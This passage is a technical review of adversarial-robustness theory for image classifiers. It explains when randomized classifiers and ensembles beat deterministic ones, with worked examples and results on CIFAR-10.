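Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, dropped the penalty and let the attacker randomise too. They proved that the lowest error a randomised classifier can achieve against an attacker who knows it equals the highest error an attacker can force without knowing the classifier. The proof requires a bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition. The plain error rate meets both requirements for two-class networks with continuous activation functions. The game therefore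 has a well-defined value, but a deterministic classifier might also achieve it.

Their own example illustrates the difficulty. Half of the data lie at 0 and have the label −1. The other half have the label +1 and lie at 1 or −1 with equal probability. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier answers +1 only below −0.5, and another answers +1 only above 0.5. Each is wrong on a quarter of the data without an attack and on all of it under attack. Choosing between them at random lowers the error under attack to 75%, because a point at 0 can move left to fool the first or right to fool the second, but can't do both. But a deterministic classifier that always answers +1 does better than this random mixture, since it is wrong only half the time, even under attack.

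Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that with two classes, some deterministic classifier is always at least as robust as a given random one. Let *h*(*x*) be the probability that the random classifier answers +1. This classifier is equivalent to one that draws a threshold between 0 and 1 at random and answers +1 if *h*(*x*) is above it. The best attack on an image labelled +1 is to make *h* as low as possible, whatever the threshold is, so keeping the threshold secret doesn't help the defender. The random classifier's error under attack is therefore at least the average error over all fixed thresholds, and the best fixed threshold has an error no higher than that average.

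In the example, *h* is 0 around the middle and 0.5 on either side. Any threshold below 0.5 gives a classifier that is always wrong under attack, and any higher threshold gives one that always answers −1 and is wrong half the time. These error rates of 100% and 50% average to the mixture's 75%.

The theorem applies to any two-class random classifier, including one with a latent layer. The deterministic replacement compares the probability of each answer over all draws with a threshold, and the best threshold may not be one half. A defender who uses a finite number of draws can only approximate this replacement.

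### When mixing helps

The deterministic classifier that does better may lie outside the family that the defender can train, so Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also compared a mixture with its own members. An image's "matching penny gap" is the share of members that an attacker can fool one at a time, minus the largest share that a single change to the image can fool at once. The mixture's error under attack equals its members' average error under attack minus the average gap across images.

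A mixture beats its best member only if the gap more than makes up for including worse ones. If two equally likely classifiers have error rates of 40% and 50% under attack, their average is 45%, so the mixture beats the better one only if the average gap exceeds five points. The gap can be as large as 100%, when an attacker can fool every member but no two with the same change. It is zero when the members' boundaries run parallel, because a change that crosses the farthest boundary within the attacker's reach also crosses the nearer ones. With two classes, finite mixtures also gain nothing if the family contains the union and the intersection of any two of its decision regions.

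Each setting of the noise turns a network with sampled activations into one deterministic network, or member. A fixed-noise test estimates the members' average error, and the gap between that average and the randomized network's error is the real protection from keeping the draws secret. Training has to produce members that fail under different changes to the input, and existing methods for training mixtures of networks seem poor at this. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and gained little more than one point over a single adversarially trained network. Training took four times as long for two networks and twelve times as long for four. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, note that such mixtures have proved more vulnerable than their designers first claimed. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues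 call the training methods of both Pinot and colleagues and Meunier and colleagues inadequate.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, a random classifier can have a lower error under attack than any deterministic one. Suppose there are three equally likely images from different classes, and an attacker can turn any two of them into the same altered image, but not all three. This gives three shared images, one for each pair. A deterministic classifier protects a class only if it predicts that class on both of the class's shared images. Any two classes share an image, so it can protect only one of the three, and its error under attack is at least 67%. A classifier that chooses at random between the two possible classes on each shared image has an error of 50%.

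This arrangement works when the attacker's limit is on the total length of the change to an image. When the limit is on the change to each pixel, three images that overlap in pairs always share an altered image, so the arrangement needs a ring of at least five images, each overlapping only with its neighbours. Two classes can't form a ring with an odd number of images, because neighbours must belong to different classes.

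In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) used graph theory to find three structural conditions that data must meet for randomness to help. They also constructed several datasets on which randomness substantially lowers the best achievable error.

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the two-class theorem doesn't rule out a benefit there. But the new examples require that an attacker can make images from different classes identical. At 8/255, this would require two photographs to differ by no more than 16 brightness levels at each of their 3,072 values, which must be very rare. If no two images from different classes are that close, a deterministic classifier could in principle classify every altered image correctly. Any advantage from random activations on such data would have to come from the limits of the networks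 people can train.
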